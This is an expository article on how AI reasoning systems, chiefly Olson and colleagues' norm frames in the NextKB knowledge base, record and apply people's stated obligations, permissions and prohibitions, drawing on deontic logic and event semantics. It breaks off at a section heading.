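# Norm frames and microtheories: how reasoning systems record what people say is permitted

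## What a machine needs to know about a norm

A norm is a judgment that some behaviour is obligatory, optional or impermissible, often only in a particular context. People state norms in ordinary sentences and revise them as their lives change. Norm reasoning is the part of artificial intelligence that studies programs that store these statements, work out what follows from them and check them before acting. It takes much of its vocabulary from deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Modern deontic logic is based largely on work that the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright published in 1951.

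*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) starts from the example of a woman named Karli who instructs an AI agent at three points in her life. She first says, "Do not share my medical records." After she marries, she adds, "You may tell my husband what prescriptions I'm taking." Later, when she has children, she says, "You must share my health conditions with my children." A program has to recover the speaker (here always Karli) and three other things from each sentence.

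| What Karli judges | When it applies | How she judges it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent sharing her medical records | Always | Impermissible |
| The agent telling someone her prescriptions | That person is her husband | Optional |
| The agent sharing her health conditions with someone | That person is her child | Obligatory |

Not much of this is on the surface of the sentences. "You" means the agent. "My husband" picks out a man only for a program that knows whom Karli married. And the sentence about prescriptions has no visible connection to the one about medical records unless the program also knows that prescriptions are medical records. (Once it does know, the statements conflict, which is a problem of its own.)

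The speaker matters because none of these sentences is a fact about the world at large. Karli's sister may be happy for anyone to read her file, so the program has to keep Karli's norms apart from other people's. It also has to keep what Karli said, which Olson and colleagues call normative testimony, apart from what she thinks, which they call a normative belief. From "Do not share my medical records" a program can estimate that Karli would object to her mother hearing about her prescriptions. But she may not mind, and may not have thought to make an exception for her mother.

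Social psychologists distinguish injunctive norms, which concern what people should do, from descriptive norms, which concern what people commonly do. If every receptionist at Karli's clinic gossips about patients, gossip is a descriptive norm there, even though Karli forbids it. Her three statements are all injunctive. A program that learned only by watching the receptionists would learn the descriptive norm instead of the rules she stated.

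"Descriptive" is also used in a different contrast. *A Formal Theory of Norms* (Olson, 2025) separates descriptive ethics, which finds out what norms a group of people believe, from prescriptive ethics, which tries to determine what norms are true. A record of Karli's norms belongs to descriptive ethics even though every norm in it is injunctive. The record states facts about Karli, such as that she forbids a certain act, and these are true whether or not she is right to forbid it.

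### Obligatory, optional, impermissible

Deontic logic traditionally sorts everything a person might do into exactly one of three classes: obligatory, impermissible, or optional, which means neither of the other two. Two weaker terms each cover two of these classes. A behaviour is permissible if it is obligatory or optional, and omissible if it is optional or impermissible.

The weaker terms are useful because speakers often give only the weaker information. In Olson's example, "You don't have to cook," the speaker rules out an obligation to cook but leaves open whether cooking is optional or forbidden, so a careful listener can record only "omissible". Strictly, Karli's "may" is weak in the same way, since it excludes only "impermissible", but Olson and colleagues encode such a sentence as optional. This does no harm in their system, which treats both obligatory and optional norms as permissions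 when it decides whether an action can go ahead.

One operator is enough to define all five terms. Write O(b) for "b is obligatory" and ¬ for "not":

- b is impermissible: O(¬b)
- b is permissible: ¬O(¬b)
- b is omissible: ¬O(b)
- b is optional: ¬O(b) and ¬O(¬b)

Under these definitions, the three classes are mutually exclusive if and only if O(b) and O(¬b) are never true together, as Paul McNamara and Frederik Van De Putte point out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006). Real speakers do not respect this ban on conflicting obligations. Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026) therefore drop it in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, so a behaviour can be both obligatory and forbidden without contradiction. Olson and colleagues allow conflicts in Karli's testimony but require the beliefs that the program infers from it to be consistent.

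The vocabulary also makes fewer distinctions than English does. An optional act is not always indifferent, since attending a faculty meeting may be optional and still matter. "Ought" fits badly too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "Although you can skip the meeting, you ought to attend", which is sensible advice but becomes a contradiction if "ought" means obligatory and "can skip" means omissible. A program with only three evaluations has to record "should" as one of them, which loses some of the speaker's meaning.

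A record of norms can also have gaps. The three classes are exhaustive, so in theory every behaviour has a status, but a list of what someone has explicitly said leaves many behaviours out. For instance, before any law dealt with the matter, it may have been legally undecided whether a website could store a person's search data. Similarly, Karli has presumably never said anything about her shoe size.

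### Acceptable worlds

The standard definition of obligation uses possible worlds. A possible world, as Olson uses the term, is just a set of statements describing one way things could be. Some of these worlds are acceptable from the standpoint of the actual world, meaning that everything obligatory in the actual world is true in them. A behaviour is obligatory if it happens in every acceptable world, impermissible if it happens in none, and optional if it happens in some but not others. It is permissible if it happens in at least one acceptable world, and omissible if at least one acceptable world lacks it.

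If Karli's statements about her husband and her children are the only norms, then her children know about her health conditions in every acceptable world. Her husband knows her prescriptions in some of those worlds but not in others.

The standard theory requires at least one acceptable world. If there were none, any behaviour would trivially happen in every acceptable world and also in none, so everything would be both obligatory and impermissible. The actual world need not be among the acceptable ones. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of parking fines, which people are still obliged to pay even when they leave them unpaid.

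In this picture, if doing one thing guarantees another, an obligation to do the first entails an obligation to do the second, because the second happens in every world where the first does. This is usually what a reader would expect, but it also produces Ross's paradox, in which an obligation to mail a letter entails an obligation to mail it or burn it. Engesser and Ciabattoni block the inference by not allowing "or" inside an obligation.

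Permissions are a bigger problem. Suppose Karli had said, "You may share my medical records." On the possible-worlds reading, this means that there is an acceptable world in which the agent shares some medical record. In that world it might share only her blood type, so it does not follow that sharing her prescriptions is permissible, although nearly anyone who heard the sentence would think it was. Olson and colleagues follow the ordinary understanding. In their system a permission covers the more specific behaviours under it, and they acknowledge that their rules would be unsound under possible-worlds semantics. They keep the traditional vocabulary but do not base the inferences on acceptable worlds.

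### Norms with conditions

Karli's statement about her children depends on her having some. We can't add a condition c to O(b) with the ordinary "if-then" of logic, as c → O(b), because, as Engesser and Ciabattoni point out, a formula with → is true whenever its if-part is false. For example, the formula for "If Karli is abroad, you must publish her records" is true on any day that Karli spends at home, whatever she wants.

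There is a longer and more famous reason, a puzzle that Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. Loewer and Belzer (1983), in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, tell it about a woman named Arabella. She ought to buy a train ticket to visit her grandmother. It ought to be that, if she buys the ticket, she calls to say she is coming. If she does not buy it, she ought not to call and say so. She does not buy it. The four sentences look consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. The most natural translation is:

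- O(buy)
- O(buy → call)
- ¬buy → O(¬call)
- ¬buy

In standard deontic logic, O(buy) and O(buy → call) yield O(call), while ¬buy and ¬buy → O(¬call) yield O(¬call). These two conclusions contradict each other. Moving the operator doesn't help, because it makes one of Arabella's four sentences redundant, and plainly none of them is. If the sentence about calling after a purchase becomes buy → O(call), it follows from ¬buy alone, again because its if-part is false. If the sentence about not calling becomes O(¬buy → ¬call), it follows from O(buy) alone.

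Most deontic logicians followed von Wright and introduced a two-place operator. O(b, c) means that b is obligatory given c, and it is not defined in terms of →. An unconditional norm becomes O(b, ⊤), where ⊤ is a condition that always holds. Olson calls b the behaviour of the norm and c its context.

The remaining question is how to get from a conditional norm to a plain obligation that someone could act on. Logicians call this step detachment, and there are two candidate rules for it.

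- Factual detachment: from c and O(b, c), infer O(b).
- Deontic detachment: from O(c) and O(b, c), infer O(b).

Arabella has not bought a ticket, so by factual detachment she ought not to call. But she ought to have bought one, so by deontic detachment she ought to call, whether or not she bought it. A logic that has both rules without restrictions gives both conclusions, so logicians tended to choose one rule.

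Both factual and deontic detachment have problems. The standard case against factual detachment is the norm that if Doe kills his mother, he must kill her gently. If Doe is going to kill her, factual detachment obliges him to kill her gently, which is hard to accept when he could refrain from killing her. Those who prefer deontic detachment have to explain what a conditional norm is for if meeting its condition never brings it into force. Loewer and Belzer answer that obligations change with time. Arabella ought to call while she can still visit, but ought not to once it is settled that she isn't going. On this view, Doe has no duty to kill gently as long as he can still refrain from killing.

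Olson adopts factual detachment, partly on intuition and partly on two psychological findings. In one, a picture of a library, together with the goal of visiting it, brought to mind behaviours such as being silent. In the other, people littered more where there was already litter. The library result fits factual detachment, because the norm of silence becomes active even though nobody is obliged to be in a library. The litter result seems weaker support. It shows people following a descriptive norm by doing what others have visibly done, but it doesn't show that anyone judged littering to be more acceptable there.

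A simpler argument applies to Karli's agent. Karli was never obligated to have children, so her instruction about them would never take effect with deontic detachment alone.

Factual detachment still doesn't handle exceptions. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) uses an old example about table manners. You ought not to eat with your fingers, but if you are served asparagus, you ought to. When someone is served asparagus, factual detachment yields the exception but leaves the general rule in force alongside it. Ranking worlds from best to worst creates a different problem. If nobody eats with their fingers in the best worlds, and everybody does in the best worlds where asparagus is served, then no asparagus is served in the best worlds, which implies that you ought not to be served any. The paper adds a second ranking, of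 how normal each world is, separate from the ranking of how ideal it is. Olson and colleagues instead use rules that exceptions can override.

### Reading the notation

Their system writes its knowledge in the language of NextKB, a knowledge base that descends from the long-running Cyc project. A statement consists of a predicate followed by the things it relates, all in brackets:

`(husbandOf Karli Sam)`

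The statement `(husbandOf Karli Sam)` means that Karli's husband is Sam. A question mark signals a variable, so `(husbandOf Karli ?hubby)` means that Karli's husband is some person, called `?hubby`. Within a rule, `?hubby` always stands for the same person. An `and` at the start of a bracket joins several statements into one.

A Horn clause is a rule with a single conclusion and any number of conditions. The conclusion comes first, after the arrow:

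`(<== (relativeOf ?x ?y) (husbandOf ?x ?y))`

In English: ?y is a relative of ?x if ?y is ?x's husband. To use the rule, the program has to prove every condition.

Sometimes the condition is that a proof is missing:

`(uninferredSentence (husbandOf Karli Sam))`

This is true when the program cannot prove that Sam is Karli's husband. Logicians call this negation as failure, and it is weaker than a proof that Sam is not her husband. Gupta and colleagues, who work in a related style of logic programming, write `not p` when there is no proof of p and `-p` when the program can prove that p is false. If the program has no information about p, `not p` is true and `-p` is not.

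Negation as failure makes defeasible rules possible. These are rules whose conclusion the program withdraws when an exception comes to light. The stock example, which Gupta and colleagues also use, is that birds normally fly, unless they are penguins. In NextKB's notation it would be:

`(<== (flies ?x) (bird ?x) (uninferredSentence (penguin ?x)))`

In English, the rule is that ?x flies if ?x is a bird and the program cannot prove that ?x is a penguin. If we add the fact that Opus is a bird, the program concludes that Opus flies. If we then add that Opus is a penguin, it withdraws that conclusion. In classical logic, a new premise never removes an old conclusion, but with norms this happens often. Piazza and Sabatini (2025), in *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, take their example from Plato's *Republic*: one ought to return what one has borrowed, but perhaps not a weapon whose owner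 has since gone mad.

A missing proof can count for or against a permission, depending on how the programmer writes the rule. Gupta and colleagues write "b is permissible" as `not -b`, which means that the program finds no proof that b is ruled out. If Karli's agent worked this way, it could tell a stranger anything about her that she had not thought to forbid, whereas if it had to prove that she permits the disclosure, it would withhold the information.

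## A norm as a frame with slots

Olson and colleagues store each norm as a norm frame, which is a small group of logical statements about one named thing. Every frame has the same four lines:

```
(isa <norm> Norm)
(context <norm> <context>)
(behavior <norm> <behavior>)
(evaluation <norm> <deontic>)
```

The angle brackets mark places to fill in. `<norm>` is a name the program generates to link the four lines. `<context>` is a conjunction of conditions that must hold for the norm to be active. `<behavior>` is a conjunction of statements describing an action. `<deontic>` is one of three words: `Obligatory`, `Optional` or `Impermissible`. The last three lines are the slots of the frame.

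For Karli's statement "You may share my prescriptions with my husband", Olson and colleagues give a frame equivalent to this one:

```
(isa norm2 Norm)
(context norm2
  (and (husbandOf Karli ?hubby)))
(behavior norm2
  (and (isa ?act RevealingPrescription)
       (senderOfInfo ?act SelfToken)
       (recipientOfInfo ?act ?hubby)
       (prescriptionOf ?act Karli)))
(evaluation norm2 Optional)
```

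Line by line:

- **isa:** There is a norm, and its name is `norm2`.
- **context:** The norm is active when Karli has a husband, `?hubby`.
- **behavior:** There is an action, `?act`, that reveals a prescription. The sender is `SelfToken`, the program's term for itself (the "you" in Karli's sentence), the recipient is `?hubby`, and the prescription is Karli's.
- **evaluation:** The action is optional.

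The variable `?hubby` appears in both the context and the behaviour, and it has to stand for the same man in both. Otherwise, as long as Karli was married, the frame would let the program tell anyone about her prescriptions.

The program records that the judgment is Karli's by storing the frame in her microtheory, a part of the knowledge base that holds her point of view. The frame itself doesn't identify her as the person making the judgment. If her sister said that the agent may share Karli's prescriptions with Karli's husband, the program would store an identical frame in the sister's microtheory.

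A norm without conditions, such as "Do not share my medical records", has `(and)` in its context slot. This conjunction is empty, so it has no part that could be false, and the norm is always active.

### Where the design comes from

The AI researcher Marvin Minsky introduced frames in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (1974). He proposed that people deal with a new situation, such as a child's birthday party, by recalling a structure for situations of that kind and changing the details to fit. The top levels of a frame contain what is always true of such situations. The lower levels have slots for the particulars, and a slot can restrict what fills it, for example to a person or to an object of sufficient value. Slots normally come with default values, which better information can easily displace.

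A norm frame has slots with restrictions on them, but little else from Minsky's proposal. It contains no expectations about what will happen next, or advice on what to do if they fail. It also consists entirely of logical statements, whereas Minsky thought traditional logic was poorly suited to realistic, complicated problems.

The linguist Charles Fillmore applied frames to the meanings of words. In his frame semantics, the verb "buy" brings to mind a whole sale, with roles for the buyer, the seller, the goods and the money. A sentence doesn't have to mention every role. "Karli bought a car" leaves out the seller, but a listener knows there was one. The sender and recipient in Karli's norm frame are roles of this kind.

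The philosopher Donald Davidson supplied the reason for giving things names. His essay *The Logical Form of Action Sentences* (1967) deals with a problem that philosophers call variable polyadicity. Luo and Shi illustrate it with the sentences "John buttered the toast" and "John buttered the toast with the knife in the kitchen". If buttering is a predicate, the first sentence gives it two arguments and the second gives it four:

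```
(buttered John toast1)
(buttered John toast1 knife1 kitchen1)
```

Anyone who accepts the longer sentence has to accept the shorter one. But in logic, a two-place predicate and a four-place predicate are different predicates, and neither statement follows from the other. A programmer could add a rule to connect them, but "at midnight" and "slowly" would each need another rule. A sentence can have any number of modifiers, so no fixed number of places is enough.

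Davidson solved this by treating the buttering itself as a thing, an event, and turning the modifiers into predicates of that event. In NextKB's style, the longer sentence becomes:

```
(isa butter1 Buttering)
(doneBy butter1 John)
(objectActedOn butter1 toast1)
(deviceUsed butter1 knife1)
(eventOccursAt butter1 kitchen1)
```

Now the shorter sentence is the same list without its last two lines, and any list of true statements remains true when we delete some of them. (Davidson separated only the modifiers and left John and the toast as arguments of the verb. The version that splits those off too is called neo-Davidsonian, and it is the one in Karli's behaviour slot.)

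### From events to norms

In *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022, first presented at a conference in 2021), Olson and Forbus apply Davidson's argument to norms. They point out that we rarely know all the conditions on a norm, and that we may know how common a behaviour is without knowing whether people approve of it. They conclude that a norm, like an event, should be a named thing to which a program can attach whatever it knows. Their frame has a fourth slot, prevalence, which records how often people engage in the behaviour. A frame must have a behaviour and either an evaluation or a prevalence, but the context is optional.

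The parallel between norms and events is loose. Davidson had to account for descriptions of events, which can always take another modifier. A norm has a short, fixed list of parts, and the difficulty is that some may be unknown. An ordinary four-place predicate could handle that if it had a symbol for "unknown".

There is a better parallel in the record-keeping. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, write norms as formulas instead of frames. Because later statements can override earlier ones, their operators need a third place for the time, as in Obl(a, φ, t), where a is the behaviour and φ is the context. They would need a fourth place for the speaker, but they leave the speaker out to simplify the notation. This is Davidson's problem on a small scale, since each new kind of information changes the number of places. With frames,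 the program attaches a time stamp to the norm's name and leaves the other lines alone. It can also record which sentence introduced the norm:

`(eventIntroducedNorm s1 n1)`

Here `s1` is the sentence and `n1` is the norm.

Turning a statement into an object like this is called reification. Olson says it also lets a program easily check whether someone has stated a norm of a certain kind. To find out whether Karli has ever permitted anything, the program searches her microtheory for something that matches `(isa ?perm Permission)`.

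### Cheating and the prevalence slot

Olson and Forbus, in *Learning Norms via NL Teachings*, the slides for the 2021 paper, show a frame for cheating:

```
(isa norm1 Norm)
(context norm1 Location-Underspecified)
(behavior norm1 Cheating)
(evaluation norm1 Impermissible)
(prevalence norm1 Sometimes)
```

`Location-Underspecified` is the most general concept of a location, so the norm applies everywhere. The evaluation comes from a friend's remark, "yeah we shouldn't cheat," and the prevalence comes from a separate remark by the same friend, "but we do cheat sometimes." The prevalence slot can hold `Continuously`, `Often`, `Sometimes`, `Rarely` or `Never`.

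With two slots, a program can record that people disapprove of cheating but do it anyway. Some definitions of a norm make this difficult. The computer scientist Vasanth Sarathy, drawing on work by the psychologist Bertram Malle and others, defined a norm as an instruction that enough people follow and demand that others follow. Under that definition, a school where nearly all pupils cheat has no norm against cheating, however strongly everyone disapproves of it. Olson and Forbus call this an "optimal world assumption" and drop it.

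Olson and Forbus classify a frame as an injunctive norm if its evaluation is `Obligatory` or `Impermissible`, and as a descriptive norm if its prevalence is `Often` or `Continuously`. The cheating frame is injunctive but not descriptive, because its prevalence is only `Sometimes`, even though they use cheating as their example of something that happens "quite often". Karli's permission to tell her husband about her prescriptions would be neither, because telling him is optional and she hasn't mentioned how often anyone does it. Olson and Forbus therefore call a frame only a "potential norm". Under the 2026 definition, a judgment that something is optional is also a norm.

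The two slots worked as intended in a small test. Olson and Forbus trained their program on 100 sentences that introduced norms, half about what people should or may do and half about what people actually do. The program then correctly answered all 47 questions about evaluations and all 47 about prevalence. For example, after reading "You should not steal" and "People sometimes steal", it gave `Impermissible` as its evaluation of stealing and `Sometimes` as the frequency. The test measured only whether the program retained what it had read.

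### Four versions of the frame

The definition has changed with each major publication on norm frames.

| Version | Behaviour and context | Evaluations | Prevalence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | A single concept in each slot | Five | Five frequencies |
| 2023 | Conjunctions with variables | Three | In the definition, but unused |
| 2025 | Conjunctions with variables | Six | A possible extra slot, in a footnote |
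| 2026 | Conjunctions with variables | Three | None |

In 2021 the frame for eating on the bus had `EatingEvent` as its behaviour and `Bus-RoadVehicle` as its context. Single concepts like these are too coarse for Karli's sentence about her husband. Even if NextKB had one concept for revealing a prescription and another for being married, they would not show that the man she married is the man who hears about the prescription.

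Olson and Forbus (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, made such connections possible by replacing the single concepts with conjunctions. In their frame for "it is impermissible to smoke in a house", the behaviour is that `?agent` smokes, and the context is that `?agent` is in a human residence. The shared variable means that the smoker is the person in the house. Olson and Forbus kept the prevalence slot in the definition but ignored it, because they were interested only in what people should do.

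The set of evaluations has grown and shrunk between versions. The 2021 version had the three basic classes plus `Permissible` and `Omissible`, and the frame for eating on the bus used `Omissible`. In 2025 Olson added `NonOptional`, for a behaviour that is either obligatory or impermissible, so the person has no choice about it. These weaker terms let a program record incomplete information about a norm without guessing the rest. But Olson's program for turning sentences into frames could not yet detect these terms in speech, so only a programmer could use them.

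By 2026 Olson and colleagues had returned to three evaluations. Three are enough for a program that only has to decide whether it may take an action, but they leave no way to record "You don't have to cook" as omissible. If a programmer records it as `Optional`, the program will treat it as permission to cook, which the speaker never gave.

### Frames or formulas

Most deontic logicians would instead write a formula D(b, c), which applies a deontic operator D to a behaviour b in a context c. Olson gives two reasons for preferring frames.

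One complaint is that b and c are often sentences of propositional logic, which can't represent a sentence's internal structure. Without objects, predicates and quantifiers, it is hard to represent the difference between wearing dress shoes at a wedding in America and wearing shoes in a home in Korea. This complaint is correct and, as Olson acknowledges, old, but it concerns the language inside the brackets and gives no reason to avoid the operator. In their 2024 calculus, Olson and colleagues note that they use propositional logic "merely for illustration" and that other formal languages could replace it.

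The more important reason is incremental learning, which here means building up a norm from several remarks. The argument has three premises:

1. Testimony arrives in pieces. In Olson's example, a speaker says "Mary was wearing shoes." Some time later, the speaker adds that Mary was in Korea, in the home. Later still comes the judgment: "Mary shouldn't have done that."
2. A formula needs all its parts at once. After the remark about shoes there is a behaviour to put in D(b, c), but there is no operator or context, and an incomplete formula is not a sentence of the logic.
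3. A frame can exist with empty slots. It is a set of separate statements, so a program can add the behaviour after one remark, the context after another and the evaluation at the end.

Olson concludes that a program that learns norms from conversation should store them as frames.

Olson reviews fourteen works to show that existing systems fall short, and gives one verdict for each family. Here, b and c are "expressive" in that they can describe objects and relations. Normative multi-agent systems are groups of software agents that operate under norms.

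| Family | Works cited | Expressive? | Supports incremental learning? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deontic logics | 6 | No | No |
| Logic programs | 2 | Some | No |
| Normative multi-agent systems | 6 | Some | No |

These verdicts are very broad. The "No" for the expressiveness of deontic logics is hard to accept for the whole field, since the logician Jaakko Hintikka published *Quantifiers in Deontic Logic* in 1957, and Olson's bibliography lists it. The "No" in every row of the last column seems to be the second premise applied to each family.

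The second premise is the weakest. A programmer could name an unfinished formula, put a variable in place of each missing part, and replace the variable when the speaker supplies that part. In their 2024 paper, Olson and colleagues define a norm as a tuple (an ordered list) of the agent, the behaviour, the context and the operator, and they cite the 2023 paper on norm frames as using a "similar" representation. A tuple with a blank contains the same information as a frame with an empty slot. So the argument supports naming norms before they are complete, and a frame is one convenient way to do this.

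The example about Mary is also less helpful than it seems, because only the last remark expresses a norm. If a program opened a norm frame on hearing "Mary was wearing shoes", it would have to open one for every action anyone reported. It would make more sense to store the first two remarks as facts about an event, in Davidson's way, and to create the norm when the judgment arrives. By then the program would have all the parts of the norm, so a formula would be enough.

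The later experiments have not tested incremental learning either. Olson acknowledges that the 2025 program looks for the parts of a norm only within a single sentence. If it finds no context there, it treats the norm as unconditional and fills the slot with `(and)`. Its test used 105 separate sentences. In the 2026 experiment, Olson and colleagues used dialogues with two statements of norms each, but in the example they print, each statement is a complete norm by itself.

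The best evidence for the claim is from 2021. When Olson and Forbus's program read a sentence about a behaviour and context it already had a frame for, it added the new evidence to that frame. For example, "You should not steal" could fill the evaluation slot and "People sometimes steal" the prevalence slot, in either order. The program could therefore fill an empty slot later, but this depended on the prevalence slot, which the 2026 version no longer has.

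Contexts are harder to add later. Under the rules that Olson and colleagues use to infer what Karli believes, the program has to look up each norm's context. If a frame has no context line, this step fails and the norm has no effect. If the line contains `(and)`, the empty conjunction makes the norm active all the time, even if a second context line is added. To narrow the norm, the program would have to replace the old line.

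Olson's own example of adding a context goes wrong for a different reason. Karli says, "Do not cook peppers with a plastic spatula." The program creates a frame, `norm1`, that describes this kind of cooking and has the evaluation `Impermissible`, with no context line. Later she says, "Yeah, I'm okay with it if my son is asleep." (He is a newborn and sensitive to smells.) Olson adds one statement and leaves the rest of the frame unchanged:

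```
(context norm1
  (and (sons Karli ?son)
       (doneBy ?sleep ?son)
       (isa ?sleep Sleeping)))
```

The evaluation in the resulting frame is still `Impermissible`, and Olson defines the context slot as the conditions under which the norm is active. The frame therefore now forbids cooking the peppers when the son is asleep, which is the opposite of what Karli said, and it no longer covers the times when he is awake. Olson, however, reads the frame as permission to cook them while he is asleep.

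Karli's second remark is an exception and needs its own frame, with the same behaviour, the sleeping son as its context and `Optional` as its evaluation. The original frame then needs `(and)` as its context, so that the ban still applies when the son is awake. Each remark is now recorded as a complete norm, and a pair of formulas could record the two norms equally well.

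## The behaviour slot, the context slot and the line between them

In "Do not cook peppers with a plastic spatula", Karli objects to an act with several parts. Olson's frame for the sentence has seven statements in its behaviour slot:

```
(behavior norm1
  (and (isa ?act Cooking)
       (doneBy ?act SelfToken-Indexical)
       (objectActedOn ?act ?obj)
       (deviceUsed ?act ?dev)
       (isa ?obj Peppers)
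       (isa ?dev Spatula)
       (madeOf ?dev Plastic)))
```

`SelfToken-Indexical` is the program's term for itself. The predicates `doneBy`, `objectActedOn` and `deviceUsed` connect the act to its participants. The other statements give the type of the act and identify the object as peppers and the device as a plastic spatula.

Linguists use the term "thematic roles" for the parts that participants play in an event. In the terms of eCampusOntario's *Chapter 7*, a textbook introduction to semantics, the program is the agent, the peppers are the theme (the participant affected by the event) and the spatula is the instrument. Other kinds of act need other roles. For example, Karli's norm about her prescriptions has a sender and a recipient but no instrument.

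*Event semantics* (Maienborn 2011) describes Davidson's events, such as John's buttering of the toast, as concrete particulars, each with a location in space and time. By contrast, the `?act` in Karli's norm is a variable, so the slot contains a description that many acts could fit, including acts that never happen. Karli can have this norm even if she has never seen anyone cook peppers this way.

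### Which acts a norm covers

A norm covers every act that fits its description, whatever else is true of the act. Wellwood (2026), in *Events and Argument Structure*, points out that action sentences describe events, and that we can say indefinitely many things about an event. Karli's ban on cooking peppers with a plastic spatula would still apply if the cooking happened at midnight, in Karli's kitchen, over a low flame.

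Olson uses the term "application grounds" for the set of behaviours that a norm covers. The term comes from *On the formal analysis of normative conflicts* (Elhag, Breuker and Brouwer, 2000). A behaviour B′ is in the application grounds of a norm with behaviour B if B′ entails B, meaning that B follows from B′ and background knowledge. For example, yelling loudly entails yelling, so a ban on yelling in the library covers yelling loudly there.

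A more detailed description entails a less detailed one, so each statement in the behaviour slot narrows the norm. Without `(madeOf ?dev Plastic)`, Karli's ban would extend to wooden spatulas. If the slot described only the cook and the cooking, the ban would forbid the program to cook at all.

An obligation can cover an act without requiring it. "You must cook on Monday" covers both cooking vegetables and helping to cook, and Olson and colleagues note in their 2024 calculus that either act satisfies the obligation. The application grounds of an obligation are therefore the ways of fulfilling it, whereas every act in the application grounds of a prohibition is forbidden.

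A program can't list all of a norm's application grounds, because someone could always add another detail. It can only test proposed acts one at a time to see whether each is among them.

### The entailment test

Olson gives an algorithm for this. To find out whether a planned act entails a norm's behaviour, the program takes three steps:

1. It replaces each variable in the description of the planned act with a new constant. `?act1` becomes `act1`, a name that appears nowhere else in the knowledge base.
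2. It creates a temporary microtheory, which works as a scratch area, and asserts the resulting statements there together with its background knowledge.
3. It queries the norm's behaviour in that microtheory. If it can prove every statement, the answer is true, and the program also gets back the values that it found for the norm's variables.

Olson compares the second step to imagining a world in which someone performs the act. The constants have to be new for the same reason that a proof about even numbers begins "let *n* be any even number". The program knows nothing about `act1` except what the description and its general knowledge tell it. Whatever it proves about `act1` must therefore hold for every act that fits the description. (Olson says the algorithm resembles "query freezing", a method that Murat Sensoy and colleagues published in 2012 for a policy language called OWL-POLAR.)

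Olson's worked example is about dementia. The program is considering whether to tell someone that Karli has it:

```
(and (isa ?act1 SharingMedicalRecord-Dementia)
     (ownerOfInformation ?act1 Karli)
     (senderOfInfo ?act1 SelfToken-Indexical)
     (recipientOfInfo ?act1 ?hearer1))
```

It needs to know whether this counts as sharing her medical records:

```
(and (isa ?act2 SharingMedicalRecord)
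     (ownerOfInformation ?act2 Karli)
     (senderOfInfo ?act2 SelfToken-Indexical)
     (recipientOfInfo ?act2 ?hearer2))
```

The background knowledge contains one relevant fact:

`(genls SharingMedicalRecord-Dementia SharingMedicalRecord)`

The predicate `genls` means that everything of the first type is also of the second type. For example, sharing a dementia record is a way of sharing a medical record.

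The program replaces `?act1` with `act1` and `?hearer1` with `hearer1`, and leaves `Karli` unchanged because it is already a constant. It asserts the four statements and starts the query. If `?act2` is `act1` and `?hearer2` is `hearer1`, the statements about the sender, the owner and the recipient are already in the temporary microtheory. The query asks for a different type of act, but the `genls` fact makes the asserted type a subtype of that one. Every statement in the query succeeds, so telling someone about the dementia entails sharing Karli's records, and a ban on sharing her records also bans telling someone about the dementia.

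The test fails in the other direction. If the program assumes only that it is sharing one of Karli's medical records, it cannot prove that the record is about dementia. A ban on mentioning her dementia would therefore not stop the program from discussing her blood type.

Specific people work the same way as specific types. Suppose the recipient in a norm is Sam. Telling Sam entails telling someone, but telling `hearer1` doesn't entail telling Sam, because the program can't infer that `hearer1` is Sam.

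In symbols, if P describes the planned act and N is the norm's behaviour, the test checks this:

∀x (P(x) → ∃y N(y))

In English, this means that for any things x that fit the plan, there are some things y that fit the norm. Olson and colleagues' 2026 definition treats the variables on both sides as universally quantified, which is right for the plan but can't be right for the norm. If `?hearer2` meant "everyone", the program would have to tell everyone about Karli's dementia before it counted as sharing her records. The query in the algorithm needs only one match, which is the sensible reading.

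### What the test needs to know

The dementia example needs only one background fact. An earlier example by Olson and Forbus needs several. The planned act is kicking a dog, and the norm forbids harming an agent:

```
(and (activeActors ?behavior ?agent)
     (isa ?behavior HarmingAnAgent))
```

The program sets up a hypothetical case in which `agent-1` does `act-1`, `act-1` is a kicking, and the object harmed is `dog-1`, a dog. The norm's behaviour doesn't mention kicking or dogs, and it doesn't use the predicate `doneBy`. To connect the two descriptions, the program needs the facts that `doneBy` is a more specific version of `activeActors`, that dogs are agents, and that kicking an agent is a way of harming one. With these, it can prove both statements.

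If any of these facts were missing, the query would fail, and the program would treat the norm as irrelevant to kicking a dog. The algorithm returns "false" both when two acts are unrelated and when they are related but nobody has entered the connection. Olson and the 2026 paper both acknowledge that their proofs assume the necessary background knowledge.

The names also have to match exactly. When Olson's dissertation repeats the dementia statements as they would appear in the temporary microtheory, the type's name changes to `SharingMedicalInformation-Dementia`. This is surely a slip, and any reader will understand what was meant, but a program would treat the new name as a different type unless someone had also entered a fact about it.

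A less obvious problem arises when a plan omits a detail. Suppose Karli has also said, "You may cook peppers", and the program plans to cook some with a spatula. If the plan doesn't specify what the spatula is made of, the program can't prove that it is plastic. The permission then applies but the ban doesn't, so the program goes ahead, possibly with a plastic spatula. The ban does apply if the plan names a particular spatula, such as `spatula7`, and the knowledge base records that `spatula7` is plastic, because the algorithm replaces only variables, not names. Otherwise, a ban protects Karli only if the plan includes every detail that the ban does.

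The same omission is harmless when the norm is a permission. If Karli allows cooking with a wooden spatula and the plan does not mention the material, the program can't use her permission. Missing detail can keep either kind of norm from applying, but only a missed prohibition lets the program do something Karli has ruled out.

The published experiments could not have exposed this problem. SocialBot, the dialogue agent that Olson and colleagues used to test their system, performs only one relevant kind of act, which is telling one user about another user's likes and dislikes. In Olson's dissertation, the plan for this act and the template for users' privacy norms have the same five parts: the type of disclosure, the topic, the sender, the owner of the preference and the recipient. The programmers wrote both, so a plan never lacked a detail that a norm depended on. A household robot's plans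 might lack such details.

### What the behaviour slot can't hold

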